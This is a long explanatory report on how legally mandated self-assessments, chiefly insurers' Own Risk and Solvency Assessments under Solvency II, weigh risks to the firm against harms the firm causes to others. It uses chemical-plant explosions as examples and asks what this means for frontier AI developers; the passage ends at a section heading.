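# Risks to the Firm and Harms Caused by the Firm in Mandated Self-Assessments: Insurers' Solvency Assessments, Double Materiality and AI Developers

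## What is the difference between a risk to the firm and a harm caused by the firm?

A mandated self-assessment is a risk assessment that a law requires a company to carry out on itself, using its own staff and methods. European insurers regularly produce an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), in which they judge what could ruin them and how much capital they need. Operators of American chemical plants must analyse what could leak or explode. Companies under the European Union's sustainability reporting rules must judge which environmental and social matters are important enough to report. Lawmakers have begun to ask for something similar from the companies that train the most capable AI models.

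A risk to the firm is the chance that events reduce its income, its assets or its ability to survive. Specialists in company reporting call this the outside-in view, because it concerns how events affect the firm. A harm caused by the firm is damage that its activities or products do to people, society or the environment, whether or not the firm ever pays for it. This is the inside-out view. The two partly overlap, because people who suffer harm sometimes sue and governments sometimes impose fines, but a firm can study one thoroughly while hardly examining the other.

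### Why lawmakers leave the assessment to the firm

A government that wants safer factories can prescribe their equipment, set a result they must achieve, or order them to identify their own dangers and plan against them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call the third approach management-based regulation. In 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to identify every stage at which food could become contaminated, choose the points at which they could control the danger, set a limit for each point and keep records. The rules let the firms choose the limits and methods.

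Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense where the government cannot easily measure the result it cares about, and where firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technical rule would fit them all. Rare disasters meet the first condition almost by definition. If a plant has not exploded in twenty years, an inspector cannot tell from its accident record whether it is safe or lucky. The firm knows the most about its risks and how to control them, and its managers are more likely to respect rules they wrote themselves. The duty also forces the firm to look for dangers that it would otherwise not have thought worth the cost of studying.

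The supervisor checks the firm's reasoning, but the extent of the check varies a good deal. American food inspectors may read a processor's plan and all the records behind it, but the processor does not need their approval before it starts work. Under a looser Massachusetts law, firms must plan to reduce their use of toxic chemicals and a state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm need not follow it and the public cannot read it.

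Coglianese and Lazer start from the premise that a firm's interests and the public's coincide only in part. They largely coincide when a food company would lose its customers by poisoning them. Firms understand better than any government how their conduct leads to harm, but they have little motive to spend money on preventing harm to others or to reveal what they know. A law that requires firms to assess themselves therefore relies on the best-informed party, which has its own reasons to examine some matters and not others.

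### One explosion, two sets of losses

The distinction is easy to see at a chemical plant, where a fence separates the firm from its neighbours. TPC Group, a Texas petrochemical company, made butadiene, an ingredient of tyres and plastics, at Port Neches, about 100 miles east of Houston. According to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, a closed-off stretch of pipe ruptured there on the morning of 27 November 2019. About 6,000 gallons of liquid, mostly butadiene, escaped and turned to vapour, which caught fire moments later.

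At the plant, the explosions did $450 million of damage, destroyed the butadiene unit and stopped production indefinitely. They also injured two employees and a security contractor. Beyond the plant, the CSB counted another $153 million of property damage, and county officials reported minor injuries to five residents. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that more than 50,000 people had to leave the area. Ships also used the nearby waterway, the country's third largest by cargo, less.

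Some of the neighbours' losses then became losses to TPC. Within a year the company said that it had settled more than 5,000 homeowners' claims and repaid the evacuation expenses of more than 18,800 residents, according to 12NewsNow's *Federal report analyzes possible cause of TPC explosion amid litigation*. In June 2022 TPC filed for bankruptcy. Its first plan would have left $5 million for junior creditors, including people with injury and property claims; a settlement raised this to $30 million, Knauth reported for Reuters that October. Baker Botts (2022), the law firm that represented TPC, announced that the bankruptcy had discharged more than 11,000 claims arising from the explosion. Even if those claimants had received the whole $30 million, the average would have been less than $2,800 a claim. Baker Botts also said that TPC had recovered nearly 90% of the $850 million limit on its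 insurance policies for property damage and lost business.

Some claimants could also seek money beyond the $30 million, because in 2023 a bankruptcy judge allowed some claims to go ahead against sponsors of the reorganisation plan, according to Law360's *TPC Group Inc*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *TPC Group LLC Settlement Information Sheet* (2024) lists $30.1 million in criminal fines and civil penalties and about $80 million of safety work that TPC had to carry out. Texas obtained a further $12.6 million. Together these government settlements come to about $123 million, which is not far below the property damage outside the fence, so the harm did cost the company money. But the fines did not compensate the neighbours, and the settlements came more than four years after the explosion, when the company had already shed most of its debts.

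In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that the party causing it does not pay. Let *p* be the yearly probability of an explosion, *D* the owner's own loss, *H* the harm to everyone else, and *r* the share of *H* that the owner bears through claims, fines and lost business. The owner's expected yearly loss is *p*(*D* + *rH*), while the expected loss to everybody is *p*(*D* + *H*). The difference, *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, is the externality, and an owner who looks only at the company's finances has no reason to spend money preventing it. If *r* were always 1, an honest assessment of risk to the firm would include all of the neighbours' losses.

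At some plants *r* is close to zero. A fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, exploded in April 2013, killing 15 people and injuring more than 260 (CSB, *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report*, 2016). The owner, West Fertilizer, carried $1 million of liability insurance. The CSB's chairman estimated that the disaster could cost as much as $230 million (PropertyCasualty360, 2013), of which the policy would have covered less than half of one per cent.

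Port Neches also shows that assessing harm to the public is not enough to prevent it. Federal rules already required TPC to assess the danger its chemicals posed to the public and to plan against it. EPA found that the company had developed a risk management programme but failed to carry it out. TPC knew that a fast-growing solid, which the industry calls popcorn polymer, was forming in some of its pipes. Its written procedures called for monthly flushing that would have prevented the explosion.

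### Two definitions of risk

International standards define risk in two different ways. The broader definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Risk management* (2018), which practitioners cite as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The guidelines concern risk "faced by organizations", and an outcome counts as a consequence only if it affects the organization's objectives. The effect may be good or bad, so the chance of unexpectedly high sales is also a risk.

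Nothing here confines the objectives to profit. An older ISO vocabulary, which InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* reproduces, gives health, safety and environmental goals as examples alongside financial ones. A chemical company can therefore make the safety of its neighbours one of its objectives, and harm to them then becomes a risk in the full sense of the definition. The company makes that choice, though, and another company with the same pipes and the same neighbours may choose otherwise. (ISO has marked the 2018 text for revision, so the wording may change.)

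The narrower definition comes from safety engineering. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published *Safety aspects* (2014), or ISO/IEC Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition mentions neither the organisation's objectives nor who is harmed. Guide 51 is therefore not simply the reverse of ISO 31000, because it counts damage to the firm's own property, such as a wrecked butadiene unit, as well as damage to a neighbour's roof.

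The choice between the two definitions determines what a company enters in its risk register, the list where it records each risk with its likelihood and consequences. The table applies both definitions to Port Neches.

| Consequence of the explosion | ISO 31000, financial objectives only | ISO 31000, neighbours' safety also an objective | Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed butadiene unit | Enters | Enters | Enters, as damage to property |
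| Lost production | Enters | Enters | Stays out |
| Damaged homes and injured residents | Enter at the sum the firm expects to pay | Enter as harm to the residents | Enter at their full severity |
| Evacuation of more than 50,000 people | Enters at the sum the firm expects to pay | Depends on how the firm words the objective | Stays out, unless someone's health suffers |
| Fines | Enter | Enter | Stay out |

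The third row matters most. Under purely financial objectives, the neighbours still appear in the register, but as a liability whose size depends on courts, insurers and the company's ability to pay. A weaker court system would reduce that liability without making the houses any safer. Guide 51 also has gaps, since a family that spends a week in a motel has suffered neither injury nor property damage.

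The definitions also lead to different remedies. Buying insurance against an explosion deals with part of the risk as ISO 31000 defines it, because it reduces the effect of uncertainty on the company's finances, but it does not change the probability or severity of the harm, which make up risk in Guide 51. The two documents also differ on how much risk is acceptable. Under ISO 31000, the organisation sets the criteria for judging its own risks. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", though drafters may also weigh cost and practicality.

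*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority for the content, because it treats protecting human life and physical integrity as the main aim. It therefore excludes any measure that does not itself reduce harm, such as transferring a risk to someone else. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards and found that the frameworks often left the definition of risk implicit. Readers of a framework that does this cannot be sure which losses the company has agreed to count.

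### Materiality, and the question for AI developers

Company reporting has its own terms for this distinction. A matter is "material" if it is important enough to include in a report, but people disagree about whom it must be important to.

An issue is financially material if it could affect the company's finances enough to matter to investors or lenders. The loss of the butadiene unit easily meets this test, but the evacuation meets it only if the resulting claims and fines are large.

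Under impact materiality, a matter is material if the company's effect on people or the environment is significant. The evacuation of 50,000 people meets this test whether or not anyone sues.

Under double materiality, a company must report a matter that passes either test. The EU kept this rule when it revised its sustainability reporting standards in July 2026, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*.

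An insurer's ORSA starts with outside-in risks, the threats to the firm's own solvency. The balance is different for an AI developer, because the gravest dangers that researchers attribute to the most capable models are to public safety, and most of the people who would bear them are neither the developer's shareholders nor its customers. In the notation above, *H* could be far larger than *D*, and no company can pay out more than it owns and has insured. Lawmakers who want developers to assess themselves could still borrow from insurers, who have practice in writing such assessments and defending them to a supervisor. But lawmakers first need to know whether an assessment designed to find risks to the firm can also find, and help to limit, the harm that the firm causes.

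## What does an insurer's Own Risk and Solvency Assessment measure, and whom does it protect?

An insurer takes money now in return for a promise to pay later, perhaps after a fire next winter or as a pension thirty years from now. The European Union's Solvency II directive (*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009) is meant to ensure that European insurers can keep those promises. It sets a minimum amount of capital for every insurer, and its Article 45 requires each one to carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the national supervisors, reproduces the article in *Own risk and solvency assessment*.

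### The 1-in-200 standard

Much of Article 45 refers to the Solvency Capital Requirement, the capital that the law obliges an insurer to hold. The requirement concerns the insurer's own funds, which are roughly what remains after subtracting its liabilities (chiefly the claims it expects to pay) from its assets. Article 101, which EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* reproduces, sets the requirement at the "Value-at-Risk" of those funds, with a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. If *L* is the amount by which own funds fall over the next 12 months, the requirement is the smallest amount *x* for which

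P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ 0.995.

An insurer should lose more than its capital requirement in no more than one year out of 200. Suppose an insurer has assets of €1 billion and liabilities of €900 million, so its own funds are €100 million. If it would lose more than €80 million in only one year out of 200, its capital requirement is €80 million and it has €20 million to spare.

The standard is weaker than it may sound. It applies to a single year, and an insurer that began every year with exactly the required capital would have about a 5% chance of ruin over ten years, if the years were independent. *x* also does not depend on how bad the very worst years are. The requirement is €80 million whether the insurer in the example would lose €90 million in such a year and have €10 million left, or lose €900 million and owe €800 million more than it owns.

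To calculate *x*, an insurer can use a standard formula, which the EU designed to fit most insurers, or its own internal model if the supervisor approves it beforehand. The formula estimates the loss from each category of risk separately, including unexpectedly high claims, falls in the value of investments, defaults by borrowers, and operational failures, and then combines the estimates. It covers only quantifiable risks. Operational risk includes legal risk, such as the cost of lawsuits, but Article 101 excludes damage to the insurer's reputation and the consequences of bad strategy.

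The Minimum Capital Requirement is lower than the Solvency Capital Requirement. An insurer loses its licence if its capital falls below this minimum and it cannot quickly make up the shortfall.

### The three parts of Article 45

A formula that has to fit most insurers will fit some of them badly, so Article 45 requires each insurer to assess its overall solvency needs, its continuous compliance with the capital rules, and how far its own risks differ from the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) gives the detailed guidelines on the ORSA and explains each one.

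A hypothetical small insurer covers houses in one river valley and plans to start selling insurance against cyberattacks. Its board has decided that no single flood may cost the company more than €30 million. This is a risk tolerance limit, the amount of risk a company has decided to accept.

To assess its **overall solvency needs**, the insurer first identifies every material risk it faces or could face in the short and long term, including risks it cannot quantify. For each risk, it decides whether to hold capital, reduce the risk by other means, or do both. For example, if its staff estimate that a severe flood would cost €50 million, which is more than the board's limit, the insurer might buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or sell fewer policies near the river. It then projects its capital needs over at least its business planning period, which here includes the first years of the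 cyber business.

The insurer chooses its own methods for the assessment, as long as it can justify them. EIOPA accepts anything from simple stress tests to elaborate economic models. The insurer may choose a stricter confidence level than the law requires, for instance because it wants a good credit rating.

| | Solvency Capital Requirement | Overall solvency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Standard formula, or an internal model that the supervisor approves | The insurer's choice |
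| Risks | Quantifiable risks only | All material risks, including reputation and strategy |
| Period | 12 months | At least the business planning period |
| Confidence level | 99.5% | The insurer's choice |
| Result | A legal minimum | The insurer's own capital plan |

**Continuous compliance** means that the insurer must meet the rules on capital and on technical provisions, the sums it sets aside for claims, throughout the year and over its planning period, as well as on the day it reports. The insurer checks more than the amount of its capital, because some of that capital may be loans that fall due within the period, and after a bad flood it may need to raise more when other insurers are doing the same. Solvency II also lets insurers value long-term liabilities with adjustments that can make their finances look stronger. An insurer that uses these adjustments must test its compliance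 with and without them.

The remaining part of Article 45 concerns the **deviation from the assumptions** behind the Solvency Capital Requirement. The insurer compares those assumptions with its own risks to find any that the formula omits, overestimates or underestimates. If the formula assumes that the houses an insurer covers are spread over many rivers, it will underestimate how much one flood could cost the company in the valley. The insurer may begin with a qualitative comparison and stop there if it finds no significant difference. If it finds one, it can ask to replace some of the formula's parameters with its own, develop an internal model, or take less risk. Comparing only the totals from its own assessment and the formula would not be enough, because they may cover different periods and use different confidence levels.

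Under Article 45, the ORSA does not set a capital requirement, so an insurer that reports an awkward risk does not automatically have to hold more capital for it. This probably makes insurers more candid. But a supervisor can still impose extra capital after concluding that the formula fits an insurer badly. The preamble to Solvency II describes this as a last resort, for cases where other supervisory measures would not work.

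### The board, the stress tests and the yearly cycle

EIOPA expects the board to direct the assessment and challenge its results, and the insurer must keep a record of how the board did so. The board approves a written policy that sets out how often the insurer will run stress tests, the data quality it needs and which events would call for an extra assessment. Before making any major decision, the board must also consider how that decision would affect the insurer's risks and capital. In the example, the board would have to do this before the company sold its first cyber policy. It need not repeat the whole ORSA, but it should work out how the latest results would change.

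A stress test estimates how a severe event, or several at once, would affect the insurer's finances. A reverse stress test starts from the insurer's failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Insurers can count on countermeasures, such as selling assets or raising premiums, only after considering whether these would still work in a crisis. For example, selling bonds would help little if every other insurer were selling them too.

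Article 45 currently requires insurers to assess themselves "regularly", which EIOPA's guidelines interpret as at least once a year. *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) makes the yearly assessment a statutory requirement. It allows small and simple insurers and many captives (insurers that cover only their own corporate group) to assess themselves every two years. The revised regime takes effect on 30 January 2027.

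An insurer must also carry out a new assessment without delay after any significant change in its risks. EIOPA's examples include a new line of business, a major change in reinsurance or investments, and the transfer of a large set of policies to or from another company. Outside events can also change an insurer's risks significantly, and EIOPA expects insurers to use their earlier stress tests to recognise when this has happened.

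Insurers send the results to their supervisor. In the Netherlands this is the central bank, DNB, whose *Solvency II* (2023) says that insurers must report at least once a year but can structure the report as they like. That freedom makes reports hard to compare. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) recommends comparing insurers of similar size, complexity and type.

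The public learns much less. European insurers publish a yearly report on their solvency and financial condition, which must contain some information about the ORSA but not necessarily its results. According to *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (Zweimueller, 2018), a presentation by EIOPA staff to Irish actuaries, EIOPA told insurers in December 2017 that this information should do more than repeat the law.

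EIOPA has consulted on deleting about 83 of 294 Solvency II guidelines, including some on the ORSA, according to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, a summary for European actuaries (Hadjistyllis, 2026). EIOPA's reason is that these guidelines repeat the revised rules or describe what insurers already do. The duties in Article 45 would remain.

### Climate change as an example of direction

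The procedure described so far concerns risk to the firm. DNB, for example, describes the ORSA's subject as material risks "that may threaten the insurer". Climate change shows most clearly what this means in practice, because it harms insurers and they also contribute to it. They pay claims for storm and flood damage, and they insure and invest in companies that burn or sell fossil fuels.

The 2025 directive adds Article 45a, which requires every insurer to assess whether it has a material exposure to climate change. An insurer that does must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it goes well beyond that. At least every three years, it must analyse their "impact on the business of the undertaking". Small and simple insurers must assess their exposure but need not do the scenario analysis. The European Union explains in the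 preamble that climate risks are hard to quantify and may emerge over a much longer period than the one-year period used for the Solvency Capital Requirement.

The insurer in the valley would ask how often the river will flood in a much warmer world, and whether its premiums could keep up with the claims. An insurer that covers coal-fired power stations would ask how much of that business would survive strict climate policy. Neither has to estimate how much its own policies and investments add to global warming. Each insurer assumes a temperature at the start of each scenario, and that temperature stays the same however many coal plants it covers.

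Whether an assessment measures risks to the firm or harms caused by it also affects the remedies. Suppose the warmer scenario shows ruinous flood claims within twenty years. The company could stop renewing policies in the valley, which would reduce its risk and improve its next ORSA. But the river would flood as often as before, and the householders would bear the whole loss. An assessment of harms caused by the firm would have to count their loss of cover, but Article 45a does not require this.

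A separate amendment in the same directive, however, lets supervisors ask larger insurers how their activities might endanger the financial system, which financial law calls systemic risk.

### What supervisors have found

Supervisors have reviewed how well insurers carry out ORSAs, but did not test whether insurers with better assessments fail less often. EIOPA (2017) summarised national supervisors' first findings in June 2017. Most insurers had made good progress, but EIOPA wanted boards to be more active in the process and to use ORSA results in their strategic decisions.

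Zweimueller gave more detail of the same review, which described the position at the end of 2016. Insurers had chosen suitable time horizons and involved the right specialists. But they did not always include all the risks that could threaten them, and in many cases their analysis had no link to their business model or to management's planned actions. Their stress tests, including reverse stress tests, needed improvement. Smaller insurers also needed to improve their data. The presentation gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how common each fault was.

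EIOPA also found that insurers relied too much on the standard formula, though the regime was only a year old. This is a serious fault because the main reason for leaving an assessment to the firm is that the firm knows its own risks best. If an insurer adopts the regulator's formula, the supervisor learns little new. The insurers also had every reason to study these risks, which threatened their own survival.

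In 2024 EIOPA reviewed how insurers had responded to its 2021 opinion on climate change, which set out much the same two scenarios that Article 45a now makes compulsory. The sample covered about 85% of the European market but only around 26% of the companies, so it consisted largely of bigger insurers. According to EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise* (2025), most of them now included climate scenarios in their ORSAs, unlike in 2021. Many had quantified the risks, and a growing number had linked the results to specific actions.

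The same review found that insurers differed widely in whether they considered themselves materially exposed. In several cases, results differed between countries whose insurers had comparable exposures, and EIOPA did not think the insurers' risks could fully explain the differences. It suggested that insurers may be applying different thresholds, methods or "levels of ambition". Many insurers also lacked good data and struggled to look further ahead than they usually do in an ORSA.

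These differences will matter more from 2027, because Article 45a will not require an insurer to analyse any scenarios if it finds its exposure immaterial. The insurer will have to justify that finding to its supervisor, so much will depend on how closely supervisors check it.

### Why protect policyholders by protecting the insurer?

Solvency II requires insurers to study threats to themselves, but the main objective of supervision under the law is to protect policyholders and beneficiaries, according to Article 27, which EIOPA's *Main objective of supervision* reproduces. The preamble adds financial stability and fair markets as further aims, which must not undermine the main one. *Re/insurers' ORSA implementation progressing, but improvements needed* (Gallin, 2017) reports that when EIOPA published its findings in 2017, its chairman called the ORSA crucial to protecting European consumers.

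A policyholder pays premiums first and depends on the insurer being able to pay claims later. The worst harm an insurer can ordinarily do to its customers is to run out of money before paying their claims. An insurer with enough capital to survive a very bad year can still pay them, so its solvency can serve as a measure of their safety. The European Union treats the two as almost interchangeable in the preamble to its Solvency II Directive, which describes the purpose of the Solvency Capital Requirement as limiting ruin to one case in 200 or, alternatively, as giving insurers a 99.5% chance of meeting their obligations to policyholders over the next year.

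This is a good argument, and it does not depend on insurers caring about their customers. In the notation used for Port Neches, *p* would be the yearly probability that the insurer fails, *D* what its shareholders lose and *H* the claims that go unpaid. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so they might accept a higher *p* than policyholders would want, but the law sets a maximum for *p*. The ORSA lets the supervisor check whether the standard formula has underestimated *p* for a particular company.

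However, this argument covers only the harm caused by an insurer's failure, because failure hurts both shareholders and policyholders. An insurer can also harm people in ways that have no effect on its finances or even improve them.

Mis-selling can waste customers' money while making the insurer more solvent. For example, an insurer that sells unemployment cover to pensioners collects premiums and will never have to pay a claim.

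Refusing valid claims has a similar effect. Suppose that an insurer wrongly rejects claims worth €5 million and expects lawsuits, fines and lost customers to cost it €1 million, leaving it €4 million better off. Its ORSA should include the €1 million as legal and reputational risk, but would not count the policyholders' €5 million as a loss. The IAIS note gives a small example of this point of view in its sample statements of the risks that insurers are willing to take. One statement promises to "promptly take action to address customer complaints and regulatory concerns". The complaints appear there as something for the insurer to manage, alongside its capital ratio and its brand.

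European law deals with these harms mainly through other rules. The preamble to Solvency II calls for customers to receive the information they need before they sign a contract, and for arbitration or a comparable procedure when they have a dispute with an insurer that covers their legal expenses. Pradier and Chneiweiss, in a chapter on insurance regulation, likewise treat business conduct and consumer protection as market regulation, separate from the rules on solvency. The ORSA can be narrow because policyholders have other protections.

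People with no insurance contract have less protection. Solvency II defines a beneficiary as someone "entitled to a right under an insurance contract", which excludes most people an insured business might injure. The fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had a $1 million liability policy, which covered only a small fraction of the damage. If a European insurer had written that policy, it would have counted a possible loss of about $1 million in its ORSA, before legal costs and reinsurance. Lowering the limit to $500,000 would have halved that possible loss without making the depot any safer for the town.

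## Do insurance rules now ask what insurers do to others?

The European Union's 2025 changes to Solvency II, which take effect on 30 January 2027, will extend the rules to harm that insurers do to others, but only to systemic risk, meaning danger to the financial system.

### What the directive adds to Article 45

Every insurer will have to consider the economy and the markets in its ORSA, including interest rates, share prices, inflation, its links with other financial firms, and catastrophes such as pandemics. It must also check that it could pay what it owes on time in a crisis, but both requirements still concern risks to the firm.

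A supervisor can ask for two further analyses if it gives its reasons. The inward analysis covers dangers to the whole system that could affect the insurer's risks, strategy or capital needs, such as a recession or a rush by investors into the same assets. The outward analysis covers the insurer's activities that may affect the economy or the markets and "have the potential to turn into sources of systemic risk". Small and simple insurers are exempt from both, as are other insurers to which the supervisor has granted the same relief.

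Article 45 requires only "consideration and analysis" of these matters. Like the rest of the ORSA, this analysis does not set a capital requirement. A companion change to the investment rules goes further by letting the supervisor require an insurer to take systemic concerns into account when deciding its investment strategy.

### A forced sale of bonds

A hypothetical life insurer has assets of €60 billion, including €10 billion of one type of corporate bond. Other investors hold another €90 billion of the same bonds. When interest rates jump, customers cash in their savings policies to get a better return elsewhere, and the banks on the other side of the insurer's interest-rate contracts demand cash as security. The insurer needs €4 billion within a week but has only €1 billion in cash, so it sells €3 billion of the bonds. In this example, a sale of that size lowers the bonds' price by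 2%.

The insurer loses at most €200 million, or 2% of its holding, and an ordinary ORSA should include that loss. It would leave out the €1.8 billion that the other investors' bonds lose in value. In the notation used for Port Neches, *D* is €200 million, *H* is €1.8 billion and *r* is close to zero, because nobody can sue an insurer for selling its own bonds.

Not all of that €1.8 billion threatens the financial system. A pension fund that plans to hold its bonds until they mature may not need to do anything when their price falls. But an investment fund that bought them with borrowed money may have to sell, which lowers the price again and puts pressure on other such funds. The outward analysis should therefore examine the size of the fall, who else holds the bonds and how they paid for them.

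In the inward analysis of the same event, the insurer assumes that other investors are selling and works out how this would affect its own bonds, its access to cash and its capital.

An insurer can be solvent and still do this kind of damage. EIOPA's 2024 stress test tested European insurers against a severe market shock. In aggregate, they still had 123.3% of the capital they needed, but they had a cash deficit of €40.9 billion, according to Management Solutions' *Insurance stress test 2024*. Insurers then reduced the deficit through countermeasures, but if these included selling assets, they might have passed some of the strain to the markets.

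The simplest way for insurers to avoid a forced sale is to have more cash available, so the directive also requires liquidity risk management plans, in which they show that they could meet their obligations under stress. These plans could do more to prevent forced sales than the outward analysis.

### The international origin of the idea

After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators first focused on listing the individual insurers whose failure could endanger the financial system. In 2019 the IAIS, the international association of insurance supervisors, adopted its Holistic Framework, which also covers risky activities across the sector. IAIS principles distinguish inward risks, which reach insurers from outside, from outward risks, which insurers pass on to the financial system and the wider economy. Article 45 now divides its two analyses in much the same way.

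EIOPA's *Proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards on applicability criteria for macroprudential analysis* (2024) names the Holistic Framework as its model. ("Macroprudential" means concerned with the stability of the whole financial system.) EIOPA says insurers can cause a systemic event directly, if one very important insurer or several together fail, or indirectly, through risky activities or by many of them reacting alike to the same shock.

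The forced sale is the indirect kind because no insurer in the example fails. The outward analysis extends the ORSA because it can include harm caused by an insurer that survives.

### Which insurers must do the analyses

The directive leaves EIOPA to draft a standard on how supervisors should choose insurers. EIOPA's 2024 proposal covered groups with total assets above €12 billion, and insurers of that size outside such groups. Supervisors could exclude a company if the work would be disproportionate. They could also add a smaller one because of its close links with other financial firms, its exposure to sudden demands for cash, its use of derivatives, or the difficulty of replacing its services.

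In its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on criteria for selecting insurers* (2024), the trade federation Insurance Europe opposed any threshold. It said that a large insurer is not necessarily a dangerous one, and that a €12 billion threshold would cover nearly every life insurer in Denmark and Sweden. If EIOPA insisted on a threshold, the federation preferred the international one, which it described as applying to internationally active groups with more than $50 billion in assets. It also argued that a threshold could not legally replace the "reasoned request" in Article 45, because the supervisor must explain why it has chosen a particular company.

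The final draft that EIOPA (2025) sent to the European Commission on 17 November 2025 raised the threshold to €20 billion and kept the risk-based criteria. The life insurer in the example would exceed the threshold three times over. The federation's legal point still has some force, since a supervisor could easily treat size as a sufficient reason and never explain which of the company's activities might harm the markets.

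The standard is not yet law. The Commission's three months to decide whether to adopt it ended in February 2026, and it does not appear to have published a decision. The duty comes from the directive, so supervisors can probably make requests in 2027 even without the standard, though supervisors in different countries might then choose very different companies.

### How supervisors combine the answers

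Suppose five insurers like the one in the example each report that, in a crisis, they would sell €3 billion of the same bonds, which would lower the price by 2%. Each report may be reasonable on its own, but a supervisor who adds them up will find planned sales of €15 billion. If the price falls in proportion, it will drop by 10%, and each insurer will lose about €1 billion on its holding instead of €200 million. To raise €3 billion at the lower price, each would also have to sell bonds that were worth €3.3 billion before the crisis, which would push the price down further.

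The directive sets up a cycle for finding such patterns. The supervisor analyses the assessments of all the insurers that received a request, combines the results and tells those insurers what to consider in their next ORSAs. It must share any systemic concerns with the insurer, along with figures the insurer needs for its assessment. In the example, it could tell all five to assume a 10% fall. If another national body is responsible for financial stability, the supervisor must pass its findings on and work with that body. Each year it also sends EIOPA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, a list of the insurers it sent requests to.

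This procedure partly addresses another objection from Insurance Europe, that an insurer will find it very difficult to judge its own contribution to systemic risk because so much depends on what others do. The five insurers could not have discovered the 10% fall alone. But they could report their own holdings and plans, which the supervisor would otherwise have to guess, and the supervisor could then work out the combined effect.

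The feedback goes into the next assessment, which is usually a year away, whereas markets can collapse in a week. The directive gives supervisors new powers to intervene when an exceptional shock hits the whole sector (Hausruckinger and Hanika, 2026, *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation*). But the European Commission (2025) has classed the standard on how to recognise such a shock as "non-essential".

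Insurance Europe also warned that considering systemic risk could conflict with policyholders' interests. In the example, the insurer could protect the market by selling its bonds slowly, but its policyholders would bear the extra loss if prices kept falling. The insurer could avoid this choice by holding more cash, but cash usually earns less than bonds. The directive requires the insurer to analyse its effect on the market, but Article 45 does not specify how much policyholders should give up to reduce that effect.

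Managers have a motive to do the outward analysis badly. Hausruckinger and Hanika argue that managers may concentrate on short-term results and overlook the harm systemic spillovers do to society, and that some insurers may treat the ORSA as a mere compliance exercise. They give this as a reason for close supervision but don't measure how often it happens. The temptation is probably stronger in the outward analysis than in the rest of the ORSA, because the losses the outward analysis uncovers fall mostly on other people.

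### Harm to markets and harm to people

The outward analysis covers harm to others only if it could threaten the financial system. It would not cover the harm done by an insurer that wrongly rejects €5 million of valid claims, because the sum is far too small. Nor would it cover the harm from insuring a badly run chemical plant, even if an explosion would kill its neighbours, because the damage would not destabilise financial markets.

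EIOPA's case for the new analyses is also partly about insurers' own safety. In its 2024 proposal, EIOPA expected a wider ORSA to help prevent insurers from failing and to limit excessive concentrations of risk. Achieving these aims would protect the public, but careful shareholders would also want them.

Article 45 would rarely require an insurer to analyse its effect on the climate. The outward analysis concerns activities that may affect economic and market "developments", and the directive's list of these includes climate change, so financing coal mines might seem to qualify. But the activities must also have the potential to become a source of systemic risk, and one company's share of global warming rarely would. Even if it did, the insurer would have to examine the danger to the financial system, without having to estimate harms such as deaths from heat.

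### The new sustainability plans

The directive covers environmental and social matters mainly in a new Article 44(2b). Insurers must draw up plans, with measurable targets, to manage the financial risks from sustainability factors, including the risks of moving to a low-carbon economy. They must consider the latest reports of the EU's scientific advisers on climate change when setting the targets, and publish the targets every year.

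The risks in question are the insurer's own, although this sounds close to a duty to reduce harm. An insurer that covers coal-fired power stations might aim to halve its income from coal by 2035, because strict climate policy could destroy that business. If it stopped covering them, this might also help the climate. But it could instead sell only one-year contracts, so that it can leave quickly when the climate policy arrives. That would reduce its financial risk, but the power stations would burn as much coal as before.

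EIOPA's *Proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards on management of sustainability risks* (2024) discusses the insurer's effects on the world under the heading "Double materiality", a term from company reporting. It says insurers should consider these effects only "to the extent that they affect the own financial risks undertakings are exposed to". The insurer would therefore count only *rH*, the part of the harm that comes back to it as financial risk, rather than the whole harm, *H*. The campaign group ShareAction welcomed the proposal for integrating double materiality into risk management, but under the full double materiality rule a serious harm would matter even if *r* were zero.

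If an insurer also publishes a climate transition plan under the EU's sustainability reporting law, the actions in that plan and its risk plan must be consistent, which could make the risk plan stronger. For example, an insurer that has publicly promised to stop financing new coal mines could not easily base its risk plan on expanding that business. The commitment to reduce harm would still come from the published plan, not from Solvency II.

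The detailed rules for the plans may never be adopted. EIOPA was due to submit its final standard by 29 January 2026, but the Commission had put it on a list of "non-essential" measures in October 2025. According to CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*, the Commission will not adopt measures on that list before 1 October 2027, and it intends to propose changing or repealing some of the mandates behind them. In EIOPA's *3630* (2026), a reply to a question submitted that August, the authority confirmed that it had published no final report for this reason. The directive still requires insurers to have a plan, but they will have to begin without common methods.

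### The investment duty in the 2021 rules

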